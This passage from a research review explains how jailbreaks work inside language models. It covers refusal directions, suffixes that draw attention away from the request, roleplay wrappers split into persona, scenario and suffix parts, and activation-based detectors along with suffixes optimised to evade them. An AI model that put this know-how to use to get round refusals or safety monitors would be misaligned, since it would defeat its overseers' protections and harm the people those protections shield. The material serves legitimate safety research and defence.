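Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. As with patching, these terms apply only to the conditions tested. The team removed the component along this direction at every layer and token position, so the result doesn't show where the model computes refusal. They also ran both tests on plain requests, so the direction is a good candidate for what a jailbreak changes, but a jailbreak could in principle stop a refusal some other way.

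The meaning of the direction is also uncertain. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction because of what it does, but say it might represent harm or danger instead. The yoga reply fits either possibility, since it could come from a push towards refusing or towards classing yoga as dangerous.

### An optimised suffix draws attention away from the request

Arditi and colleagues examined how a jailbreak affects this direction by studying one optimised suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of the 13 models. They ran the model on 128 harmful requests, each with no suffix, with the optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controls for the effect of adding meaningless text.

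At the last token of the prompt, the activations for plain harmful requests aligned closely with the refusal direction. Adding the random suffix made little difference, but adding the optimised suffix greatly reduced the alignment, to about the level of harmless requests.

The team then looked for the attention heads responsible. They measured how much each head directly contributes to the refusal direction by taking the component of its output along that direction, and selected the eight heads with the largest contributions on harmful requests. With the optimised suffix, these contributions were sharply lower than on the same requests with a random suffix or no suffix.

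At the last token, these heads normally attend mainly to the request, but the optimised suffix also made them attend more to the suffix and less to the request. This suggests that the jailbreak works by shifting the heads' attention to the suffix, so that they copy less information about the harmful request to the last position and the refusal direction is only weakly active there.

The evidence for each step in this route comes from measuring the unedited model. Arditi and colleagues did not restore the heads' attention or outputs to see whether refusal returned, so they cannot rule out that an earlier change reduced both the heads' contributions and the model's tendency to refuse. A patching experiment could test this, and the random suffix would be a convenient source of replacement activations because it has the same length as the optimised one. They say that their analysis covers only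 one model and one suffix and does not fully explain how suffixes work.

### More than one refusal direction

Finding one direction that controls refusal does not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used gradient descent, instead of averaging activations, to search for directions with chosen effects. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

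Directions found by gradient descent had fewer side effects than the difference-in-means direction. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 without any intervention. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered its score to 52.8, while removing the one found by gradient descent lowered it only to 56.7. On average, the drop was about 40% smaller with gradient descent. This suggests that the difference-in-means direction includes things other than refusal.

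The team then searched for what they call concept cones, regions where any non-negative combination of several basis directions also controls refusal. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Five is approximate, because the least effective sampled directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, particularly in smaller models.

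A cone does not show that the model has several refusal mechanisms. Its basis directions are orthogonal (at right angles), so removing one from an activation leaves the others unchanged in that activation. Later layers can still make one depend on another. Suppose layer 10 stores a signal in the first number of its activation, and layer 11 copies it into the second. The two numbers lie along orthogonal directions, but deleting the first at layer 10 also removes the copied signal from the second at layer 11. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence between the difference-in-means direction and a refusal direction orthogonal to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

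They therefore introduced a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They measured alignment at the last token of harmful requests, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. They still found several refusal directions when they penalized violations of this condition during the search. Removing any one of them produced many more harmful answers than removing a random direction, although the directions found later had weaker effects.

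In Gemma 2 2B, the rate of harmful answers rose with each additional independent direction removed. With four or more removed, it exceeded the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This is good evidence that the independent directions capture different parts of refusal, but weaker evidence that each belongs to a separate mechanism, because partial disruptions of one mechanism could also add up. The team also optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may limit how distinct the directions are.

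These interventions, like those of Arditi and colleagues, were on plain requests. To test whether text alone could shift one of the new directions, the team optimised suffixes to produce a compliant opening and to reduce alignment with the first independent direction. The suffixes did reduce the alignment, so a prompt can shift this direction. They jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. The experiment does not establish that this shift caused the jailbreaks, because the search also rewarded a compliant opening, which the suffixes could have produced by other means.

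### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so contrasting the two kinds of request mixes refusal with harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix strongly suppressed their refusal direction, whereas earlier researchers had found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results could be right if the model represents refusal and harmfulness separately.

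*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes the two using the model's mistakes. The model answers some harmful requests even without a jailbreak, and it refuses some harmless ones. The team averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for answered harmless requests, then checked which group the mistakes resembled.

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request, and by refusal at the last token of the whole prompt, after the assistant-start tokens. When the model answered a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position and those for other answered requests at the second. Wrongly refused harmless requests followed the same pattern, resembling other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second.

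*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* derives a harmfulness direction from the first position and compares it with the refusal direction. The paper's slides report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, so the two directions are nearly orthogonal. But Wollschläger and colleagues showed that near-orthogonality alone is not evidence that two directions do different things.

Steering with either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests. A refusal therefore did not show whether steering had made the model represent the request as harmful or had pushed it directly towards refusing. Distinguishing these effects required a task in which they would lead to opposite answers.

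In their solution, the *reply inversion task*, they describe the user's request to the model and ask whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. A harmful request now calls for the word that sounds compliant, and a harmless request calls for the word that sounds like a refusal. The slides give these examples:

| Request | Answer without steering | After steering along the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
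|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful (making a weapon) | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for the cake request from "No" to "Certainly", as expected if the model now represents the request as harmful. A push towards refusal words would have favoured "No". Adding the refusal direction left the answer as "No", but this is weak evidence on its own because an intervention with no effect would give the same result. The harmful request provides stronger evidence, because adding the refusal direction changed that answer from "Certainly" to "No".

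The refusal direction may have produced that last result by making the word "No" more likely, or by making the model represent the weapon request as less harmful. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the other experiments, in which adding the same direction made models refuse harmless requests. The team's conclusion that the two directions have different effects is therefore more likely.

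The meaning of "refusal" here is less clear. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from refusing to answer it. One of the paper's authors replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may act quite shallowly, by triggering words that express refusal. The author expected that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No". According to the same post, harmfulness directions may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent.

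The team also scored jailbreak prompts for harmfulness and refusal by their distance from each group's average. Jailbreaks lowered the refusal score overall, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some kinds. The harmfulness score detected 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks in Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, detected 17.8%. Information about harm therefore remained in most of these prompts, though in a quarter of them it was too weak for the detector.

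These jailbreak results come from measuring activations, whereas the inversion task intervenes on them. The measurements make it plausible that some jailbreaks interrupt the step from recognizing harmfulness to refusing. To confirm this, researchers would have to restore the refusal direction in a jailbroken run, or show that the surviving harmfulness signal would have caused a refusal without the jailbreak's other effects. Chowdhury and colleagues pursue this question with roleplay jailbreaks, measuring activations at both the request and the assistant-start tokens.

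### Whether jailbreaks share one mechanism

If all jailbreaks work through the same internal change, a defence that reverses it should stop even new kinds of attack. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) provide the main evidence for a shared mechanism in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They studied 25 types of jailbreak, 352 harmful requests and four models. For each type, they calculated a jailbreak vector, the average change in activations when the jailbreak version replaces the plain request. This is a difference in means, but here the requests are harmful on both sides of the comparison.

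The researchers used the vector from one type of jailbreak to steer the model away from complying with other types, with random vectors as a control. Steering with the jailbreak vector made the other jailbreaks less effective, even when their wording had little in common with the first type.

Ball and colleagues then proposed that the jailbreaks have a common effect of suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness. Effective jailbreaks did reduce the activations' alignment with a harmfulness direction. However, this evidence comes from measuring activations, not changing them, and the size of the reduction had no clear relationship with how often a type of jailbreak succeeded. Suppressing this representation may therefore contribute to some jailbreaks without being the reason that all of them work.

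Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, a total that probably includes the 300 requests with no attack applied. They ran these on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used an automated grader to decide which attempts had succeeded. They trained probes to predict success from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

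The probes were over 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% accurate for the other two when tested on attack methods that were in the training data. The team then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods at a time and tested each probe on the method left out. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing, though accuracy was consistently higher for Ministral-8B. Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

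Poor transfer between probes is weak evidence for this, because a probe can predict success by detecting which attack method was used. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the median success rate across methods was 4% and the highest was 40%. Suppose a researcher makes 300 attempts with each of two methods that have these rates, and gets 120 successes with the stronger method and 12 with the weaker one. The researcher then balances the data, as Kirch and colleagues did, by keeping all 132 successes and a random 132 failures, about 81 of which will come from the weaker method. A probe that predicts success for every attempt with the stronger method and failure for every attempt with the weaker one is right about 201 times out of 264, or 76%.

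That is close to the accuracy of the real probes, but this probe has learned nothing about why jailbreaks work. It would fail on a third method even if all three worked the same way. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features.

Their interventions provide better evidence about causes. They edited activations in a middle layer so that the probes would predict either a successful or a failed jailbreak, and tested the effect on 100 plain harmful requests. With a linear probe, they added a multiple of the same vector to every activation. With a non-linear probe, they adjusted each activation by gradient descent, so the edit could differ between activations. They limited the strength of the edits so that the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, stayed about the same.

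Edits guided by a small neural network both increased and reduced harmful compliance more effectively than edits guided by a linear probe. The edits that increased compliance nearly doubled the success rate, and those that reduced it worked better than briefly fine-tuning the model on the same data. The advantage over the linear probe is evidence that one fixed direction does not capture everything that matters. However, edits guided by a small transformer, another non-linear probe, worked less well, so a non-linear probe does not guarantee a better intervention. The edits were also tested only on plain requests, so the results do not show whether two real attacks use the same features.

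The results of the two sets of interventions can both be right, because a vector from one jailbreak can counter another that works differently. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above zero, and that signal depends partly on an earlier harmfulness signal. On the plain request, the refusal signal is +4. A persona attack lowers it directly to −2, a change of −6. A rewriting attack lowers the harmfulness signal, which in turn lowers the refusal signal to −1. Subtracting the persona attack's change of −6 during the rewriting attack raises the refusal signal from −1 to +5, so the model refuses. The vector transfers because both attacks lower the refusal signal, although the rewriting attack does so through the harmfulness signal.

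Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, report readings that fit this kind of account. They derived a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the assistant-start tokens, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. The team then compared successful jailbreaks of three kinds at layer 27, and also measured corresponding directions while the model was writing its reply:

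| Kind of attack | Harmfulness direction on the prompt | Refusal direction on the prompt | Both directions during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Active | Suppressed | Strongly active |
| Rewriting | Suppressed | Active | Strongly active |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderately active |

The persona attack matches the pattern in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the rewriting attack matches the one that Ball and colleagues propose, so the two teams may have been describing different kinds of jailbreak. In all three cases, information about harm appeared once the model was writing the harmful answer, even if it had been missing from the prompt. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is too late to redirect the reply.

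In the rewriting attack, the refusal direction is active on the prompt but the model still answers, which is hard to explain if that direction decides whether the model refuses. Layer 27 is late in a 32-layer model, so the direction may be active there without much influence on the reply. It may also be too weak to trigger a refusal, or another component may override it. Activation readings alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The readings during the reply also require caution, because the team took them at whichever token gave each category its peak value.

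Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned models so that harmful inputs would activate both directions together. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.75 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training also included examples of refusals, which would probably have reduced attack success on their own, so the drop can't be attributed to linking the directions alone.

Models that accept images show a similar separation. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, studied three vision-language models on requests whose text is plainly harmful. Adding an image can be enough to make such a model answer, and even a blank image raised the success rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28% on one dataset. The team defined a jailbreak direction by subtracting the average activation for refused harmful inputs from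 the average for answered ones. They then measured how far adding the image moved each activation along it:

s = (h(image and text) − h(text alone)) · d

Here d is the jailbreak direction scaled to length 1. In the middle and late layers, the shift s was larger for harmful inputs that the model answered than for those it refused, and close to zero for benign inputs. Some of this difference follows from the definition of d, but the pattern also held on datasets the team had not used to calculate d. Harmful inputs were still distinguishable from benign ones even when the model answered them, and many of the harmful answers included safety warnings.

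Wei and colleagues tested the direction by subtracting the shift along it while the models ran. This made the models safer against several kinds of attack and preserved their performance on ordinary tasks. Because it intervenes on real jailbreaks, this test supports a causal role for the shift more directly than the measurements do. The team also tested attacks that remove the harmful wording from the text and convey it through the image. Earlier researchers concluded from such inputs that the models failed to recognise the harm, but Wei and colleagues argue that rewriting the text makes it hard to tell whether the image or the new wording was responsible.

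## Where refusal forms across layers and token positions

A refusal direction does not show at which layers and token positions a refusal forms. Arditi and colleagues removed their refusal direction at every layer and token position at once. Hu and colleagues used causal tracing to look for these locations. They patched one small region at a time, mapped which regions were enough to make the model refuse, and used the map to design a jailbreak detector.

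### The map for one pair of prompts

For the first map, Hu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct how to make a bomb and, in a separate run, how to make a cake. They copied residual-stream states from the bomb run into the cake run, at one token position and three neighbouring layers at a time. Each cell of the resulting grid shows how readily the model produced "I'm sorry" and whether it then refused the cake request.

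Patching the key word had a strong effect from the early layers onwards. This is unsurprising because, in early layers, the residual stream at that token holds little besides the word itself, so the patch is close to replacing "cake" with "bomb" in the prompt.

The question mark after the key word is the same token in both prompts and starts with the same vector, so patching it in the early layers did almost nothing. Patching it in the middle layers had the strongest effect on the map. Only attention moves information between positions, so attention heads must have copied something about the bomb to the question mark by that depth. Hu and colleagues call this position the refusal onset and argue that the model constructs its refusal there. But the patch doesn't establish this, because it replaces the whole vector, which might contain a decision to refuse or only the information that the request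 concerns a bomb.

The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last token of the prompt. Some of that recovery may come from the last token's closeness to the output. *COSMIC* (2025), which describes a method for finding refusal directions, reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. Four of the template tokens after the request scored highest between layers 25 and 35, but scores at the last token rose sharply in later layers. The paper treats these late scores as likely false positives and filters them out.

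The scoring rule, however, probably understates the last token's importance. Patching that token's state in the final layers controls little beyond the first token of the reply, because the model computes later tokens partly from earlier positions, which still hold states from the cake run. If the patched model begins with "I'm" but continues with "happy", the cell does not count as a refusal.

### Averages over more pairs

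Hu and colleagues repeated the procedure on 40 pairs and recorded how often each patch produced a refusal. The average map had the same shape, with a strong effect at the key word, a concentrated effect just after it in the middle layers, and a decline towards the end. Maps for three more examples, about hacking, pornography and car theft, looked similar on the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The average map also has a diagonal pattern, because the further a token is from the key word, the deeper the layers where patching it works best. Hu and colleagues interpret this as information passing from one token to the next. Heads in deeper layers could also produce the diagonal by copying information directly from the key word to more distant tokens. Blocking attention between chosen pairs of positions would help distinguish the two routes.

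A separate experiment on 160 pairs compared the token just after the key word with the final token, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The team patched one or three layers and one, three or six tokens at a time. In Llama, with three layers and one token, patching just after the key word caused refusal in more than 60% of pairs at the best layer, compared with about 30% for patching the final token.

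With six tokens, however, the final position slightly overtook the position after the key word. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overlap, since in a short prompt a six-token window ending at the last token can reach back to the refusal onset. That is plausible, but the template tokens might also hold a strong signal only in combination. Patching all the template tokens and none of the request would test this.

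### Why other experiments point to the end of the prompt

Leong and colleagues found seemingly the opposite. In runs on harmful requests, they replaced information from either the request tokens or the template tokens with information from a harmless run. Changing a few important heads at the template tokens moved the model substantially towards compliance, while changing even many heads at the request tokens had much less effect in most of the models.

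The two experiments measure different parts of the path from request to refusal. Leong and colleagues changed only what the last token's attention heads receive from one region, either the request or the template, and held the other at its harmful-run values. When they changed the request's contribution, the template tokens still contained information from the harmful request. Hu and colleagues changed a state and let the change affect every later token. The request can therefore be the source of the refusal even if the last token receives most of the relevant information through the template.

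This also fits the finding in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja found a comparable shift in jailbroken runs, from request tokens in early layers to punctuation and template tokens in later ones.

Patching may work best at a different position from the one with the largest activation. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that refusal features are most active on the closing template tokens, and suggests that earlier harmful tokens may cause them to activate.

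Refusal words also appear much deeper in the model than the middle-layer peak. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's state to get token predictions. In 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, "sorry" was the top prediction in none at layer 18, 14 at layer 22, and all 17 by layer 23. According to the paper, this does not locate a causal decision point. The result is still a reason not to equate the layer where a patch can start a refusal with the layer where a refusal word becomes the top prediction.

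A middle-layer signal may also fade before it reaches the output. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a harm direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model. This raised the score of refusal tokens locally, but the increase decayed within about two layers and was gone by the output at layer 18. Hu and colleagues used much larger patches that replaced complete states over three layers, so their success does not imply that the harm direction alone would have been enough.

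### Which of these states a jailbreak can change

None of the pairs behind the map contains a jailbreak. To get from plain requests to jailbreaks, Hu and colleagues rely on causal masking, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In symbols, the state at position i and layer ℓ depends only on the first i tokens:

h(i, ℓ) = f(x₁, x₂, …, xᵢ)

Suppose a request occupies tokens 1 to 12, an optimised suffix occupies tokens 13 to 32, and the assistant-start tokens follow. At tokens 1 to 12, the first layer receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs as it would without the suffix, so the same is true of every later layer. The suffix therefore cannot change any state at the request's tokens and can act only through its own tokens, the assistant-start tokens and the reply.

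This protects the peak on the map only if the peak lies inside the request. In the bomb prompt, only a question mark separates the key word from the end of the request. Without the question mark, the token after the key word would be a template token in the refused run and the first token of the suffix in the jailbroken run. An attacker could then control the token at the position where patching had the strongest effect.

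When an attack supplies the opening of the reply, the forced words come after the whole prompt, including the template tokens. Every prompt state is therefore "bit-for-bit identical" with and without the attack, as Kwon notes. A monitor that reads only those states is just classifying requests as harmful or harmless.

If a 300-token persona comes before the request instead, the request moves to tokens 301 to 312. Each word still starts with the same vector, but from the first attention layer onwards it can take in information from the persona. This may change every later state at the request, so masking does not guarantee that the pattern on the map will form.

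Because of causal masking, the model computes the states at the persona tokens without access to the later request, so these states are identical whether the request concerns a bomb or a cake. Information specific to the request, including whether it is harmful, can appear only at the request tokens or later. The wrapper may still change these later states for reasons unrelated to harm, a confound that Hoffend (2025) raises about Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

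### A detector as a test of the map

If jailbreaks leave the middle-layer pattern in place, a detector trained on ordinary harmful requests should also recognise jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues trained one on about 5,500 prompts, after removing those marked as jailbreaks. It is a small network that scans the residual stream over a block of middle layers. Each filter covers three layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, and the network keeps each filter's strongest response across the input.

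The team set the detection threshold using XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as asking how to kill a computer process. At this threshold, the detector wrongly flags 10% of the harmless prompts. The table gives its detection rates, followed in brackets by the share of attempts that failed even without a detector.

| Input | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
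|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 99.0% (97.9%) | 99.0% (65.0%) | 98.3% (96.9%) |
| Forced opening of the reply | 99.4% (24.8%) | 99.4% (15.0%) | 98.8% (39.8%) |
| Optimised suffix | 88.3% (71.2%) | 96.5% (44.6%) | 85.4% (88.3%) |
| Natural-language jailbreak found by automated search | 98.8% (55.6%) | 98.8% (3.2%) | 100.0% (54.4%) |

Detection was almost the same under a forced opening as for plain requests. This is expected for a detector that relies on the prompt's states, because causal masking prevents later tokens from changing those states.

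The suffix results are harder to interpret because the detection rates include failed attacks. On Llama, only 11.7% of suffix attacks succeeded, while the detector missed 14.6% of all attempts. If both figures cover the same prompts, the detector could have missed every successful jailbreak. On Mistral, 55.4% succeeded and the detector missed 3.5%, so it must have caught at least 94% of the successful ones. The same calculation gives at least 98% for natural-language jailbreaks on Mistral. The natural-language result is more surprising because masking does not guarantee that the signal survives when a request is reworded or reframed.

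For comparison, the team tested a fixed harmful-minus-harmless direction at the last token. It detected none of the suffix attacks on Qwen and 0.4% on Llama. The suffixes may well have suppressed the signal at that token, but the detector also did poorly without an attack, flagging only 13% of plain harmful requests on Llama even though the model refused nearly all of them.

The detector provides less evidence about the shape of the map. It keeps only the strongest response and discards its position, so a high score need not come from the token after the key word. A simpler version, also tested on Llama, examined each layer and token separately. It detected 80.0% of suffix attacks, compared with 85.4% for the full version, and did slightly better on plain requests and forced openings. Averaging responses over the whole input cut detection of natural-language jailbreaks from 100% to zero.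 These results are better evidence that the signal is concentrated in a few places than that it follows a particular path through the model.

The signal might also reflect phrasing rather than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's state, then tested them on harmful prompts in which they had replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure. For one dataset on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 99.5% on the original prompts to 20.6% on the harmless versions, so the classifier still flagged about four in five of the harmless prompts as harmful. When the team rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to 96.0%. The XSTest threshold gives Hu and colleagues some protection against a detector that reacts to alarming words, but less against one that reacts to how harmful requests are usually phrased.

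#### Attacks aimed at the detector

Hu and colleagues also optimised suffixes to jailbreak Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while evading the detector. Across 70 prompts, using these instead of ordinary suffixes reduced detection from 98.6% to 84.3%, but also reduced the share of prompts that produced harmful content from 25.7% to 7.0%. Only one prompt, a request for a review of a product the writer had never used, both jailbroke the model and evaded the detector. In another case, the suffix lowered the detector's score, but the model treated a request about manipulating markets as a programming question.

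The team concludes that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without destroying the request's harmful meaning. This explanation is incomplete because causal masking prevents the suffixes from changing any state at the request's tokens. The suffixes must have lowered the score through later positions, either by weakening activations there or by adding ones that the detector associates with harmless prompts. The search also prioritized evasion heavily and ran for only 50 steps, which could explain part of the fall in successful jailbreaks.

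Encoded requests expose a more basic limit. Hu and colleagues warn that the detector may miss a request in a cipher or an encoding such as Base64 if the model does not recognise its meaning, though they give no detection rates. A model that cannot decode a request is unlikely to answer it usefully, so the more worrying case is a request that the model decodes well enough to answer but represents differently from the plain requests in the detector's training data.

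### Whether the remaining signal still affects the reply

A probe can detect a signal that later layers no longer use. The forced-opening attack shows this because it leaves the prompt's states unchanged. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Kwon found that the attack reduced refusals from 100% to 3%. A harmfulness probe gave the requests the model answered under attack an average score of 0.975, about the same as for requests it refused without the attack. Adding more of the harm direction at the prompt did not restore refusal.

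The signal may still have had some influence. With a weaker forced opening, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. The probe's score predicted which requests it refused with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. This is only a correlation across 70 prompts, but it is consistent with a signal that the forced opening usually outweighs.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) took 1,000 successful suffix attacks on Gemma-2-2B and blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix at every layer. Nearly all the attacks then failed. Blocking the suffix's other connections, such as those to the opening of the reply, only occasionally stopped the attacks.

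With the suffix blocked, the template tokens can receive information only from the request and the rest of the template, much as they do in a refused run. The model is therefore expected to refuse again, but the result confirms that the unchanged request states can still produce a refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested the reverse change on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

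They also measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last template token. In successful attacks, the suffix contributed the most and the request contributed very little. Leong and colleagues found a matching change in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where successful attacks lowered the harmfulness signal at every template position they examined. In failed attacks, the signal at the last few positions started low but rose sharply in the middle layers.

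Models that reason before answering can lose the refusal signal near the end of their reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to track refusal through the reasoning of several poorly aligned models. The probe's refusal score stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the template tokens just before the answer. Ablating 3% of attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score, reduced attack success to below 10%.

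These interventions show that refusal can return when researchers weaken whatever is overriding it, but they do not establish that the returning refusal depends on the states Hu and colleagues mapped. To test that, a researcher could remove the harm information just after the key word in a jailbroken run, block the suffix as before, and check whether the model still refuses.

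## Roleplay jailbreaks followed from prompt wording to internal components

Researchers can separate an optimised suffix from the rest of the prompt because it is one block of text after the request, but a roleplay wrapper surrounds the request with ordinary sentences, each of which may have a different effect. Chowdhury and colleagues split such wrappers into parts, measured how each part changed the replies, and looked for the attention heads and MLPs responsible. Their study is the most complete attempt to trace one kind of jailbreak from its wording to the model's output.

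### Taking a wrapper apart

The team wrote four wrappers, which present the request as part of an academic analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. Each has three removable parts. The persona gives the model an identity, the scenario places the request in a fictional situation, and the suffix sets a task, rules and a cue for the answer. Unlike optimised suffixes, this one is ordinary prose. Including or leaving out each part gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of every request, from the plain request to the complete wrapper.

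The harmful requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and each request had a matched benign counterpart. The team used four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. They labelled each reply as a refusal, harmful compliance or neither.

Each part of the wrapper had little effect alone. Across the first three models, harmful compliance averaged 13.9% on plain requests. Adding only the persona raised it by 3.7 percentage points, only the scenario by 5.4, and only the suffix by 12.5. If these effects were additive, the scenario and suffix together would produce 31.8% compliance (13.9 + 5.4 + 12.5). They produced 65.8%, and the complete wrapper produced 80.2%.

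How much each part adds therefore depends on what else is in the prompt. The suffix adds 12.5 points to a plain request but 46.5 to one with a scenario. The persona adds 3.7 points to a plain request, about 31 to one with a scenario, and 14.4 to one with both a scenario and a suffix. An experiment that added each part only to the plain request would have missed most of these effects.

The exact sizes of these effects are less certain, because the judging process marked 9,302 of the 58,496 replies from all four models as ambiguous. The team calculated the results if every ambiguous or "neither" label changed in the least favourable way. The scenario would still add at least 9.9 points to a prompt with a suffix, and the suffix would add at least 17.9 to a prompt with a scenario. The results would no longer support the claim that the two reinforce each other, but it is unlikely that all the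 errors would go in one direction.

All four personas are professionals with a reason to discuss dangerous material, so these results don't show what other personas would do. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested 80 fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains, on persuasively worded harmful tasks. In Qwen3-32B, attacks succeeded 58% of the time with no persona, 40% with a moral paragon and 90% with a villain. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 46%, 14% and 75%. Rewriting the villains' tasks as immersive scenes changed the success rates by only −4 and +9 percentage points, respectively. A persona can therefore make a model safer or less safe, and an average over many personas could hide both effects.

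### Measuring what remains of the harmful–benign contrast

To follow the wrapper's effect inside the model, Chowdhury and colleagues compared harmful and benign requests with and without the wrapper. At each layer, they averaged activations over the request's tokens and, separately, over the assistant-start tokens. For each of these two places they calculated two differences in means:

r = average for plain harmful requests − average for plain benign requests

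d = average for wrapped harmful requests − average for wrapped benign requests

The projection score measures how much of the plain contrast r remains in the wrapped contrast d:

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast extends as far along r as the plain one. A score of 0 means the wrapped contrast has no component along r, and a negative score means it has reversed direction along r.

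Suppose each activation has two numbers and the plain contrast is r = (6, 8) at both the request and the assistant-start tokens, so r · r = 36 + 64 = 100. If the wrapped contrast is (6, 5) at the request, the score there is (36 + 40) / 100 = 0.76. If it is (3, −1) at the assistant-start tokens, the score there is (18 − 8) / 100 = 0.10.

The real scores were similar. The table gives averages over the last quarter of each model's layers for AdvBench requests that the model refused without the wrapper. It separates the requests that the model still refused with the wrapper from those it no longer refused.

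| Model | Request, refusal lost | Request, refusal kept | Assistant start, refusal lost | Assistant start, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

The contrast at the request is about as strong when the roleplay wrapper works as when it fails. At the assistant-start tokens, the contrast is weak in both cases, but two to three times as strong when the model still refuses. This comparison can't be made for Qwen3 because the wrappers overturned all of its refusals. The team describes the pattern as a weakening of the "safety relay", its name for the path from recognising harm to refusing.

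A low score can mean that the contrast has shrunk, changed direction, or both. In the example, the wrapped contrast at the assistant-start tokens is 32% as long as r and has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with it, so the score is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10. In Llama, the wrapped contrast was on average 29% as long as the plain one, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. The team could compare lost and kept refusals in 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper. The contrast had shrunk more for lost refusals in all 20, but its direction had changed more in only 13.

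Some of the kept groups had only two or three requests for certain wrappers, so the team repeated the comparison with one shared r, calculated from separate requests, and left out wrappers with few kept refusals. The gap between the groups persisted in every version. The same pattern of high scores at the request and low scores at the assistant-start tokens also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B and in successful program-generated roleplay prompts.

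#### Reading the scores

The scores fit the idea that the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse. However, the lower score when refusal is lost partly follows from how the team formed the groups. At the assistant-start tokens, r separates plain requests that the model is about to refuse from benign requests that it mostly answers. Once the model is no longer about to refuse, much of that difference should disappear, particularly in the last layers, where the activations are close to determining the first output token. The low score may therefore show only that refusal was lost, without explaining why.

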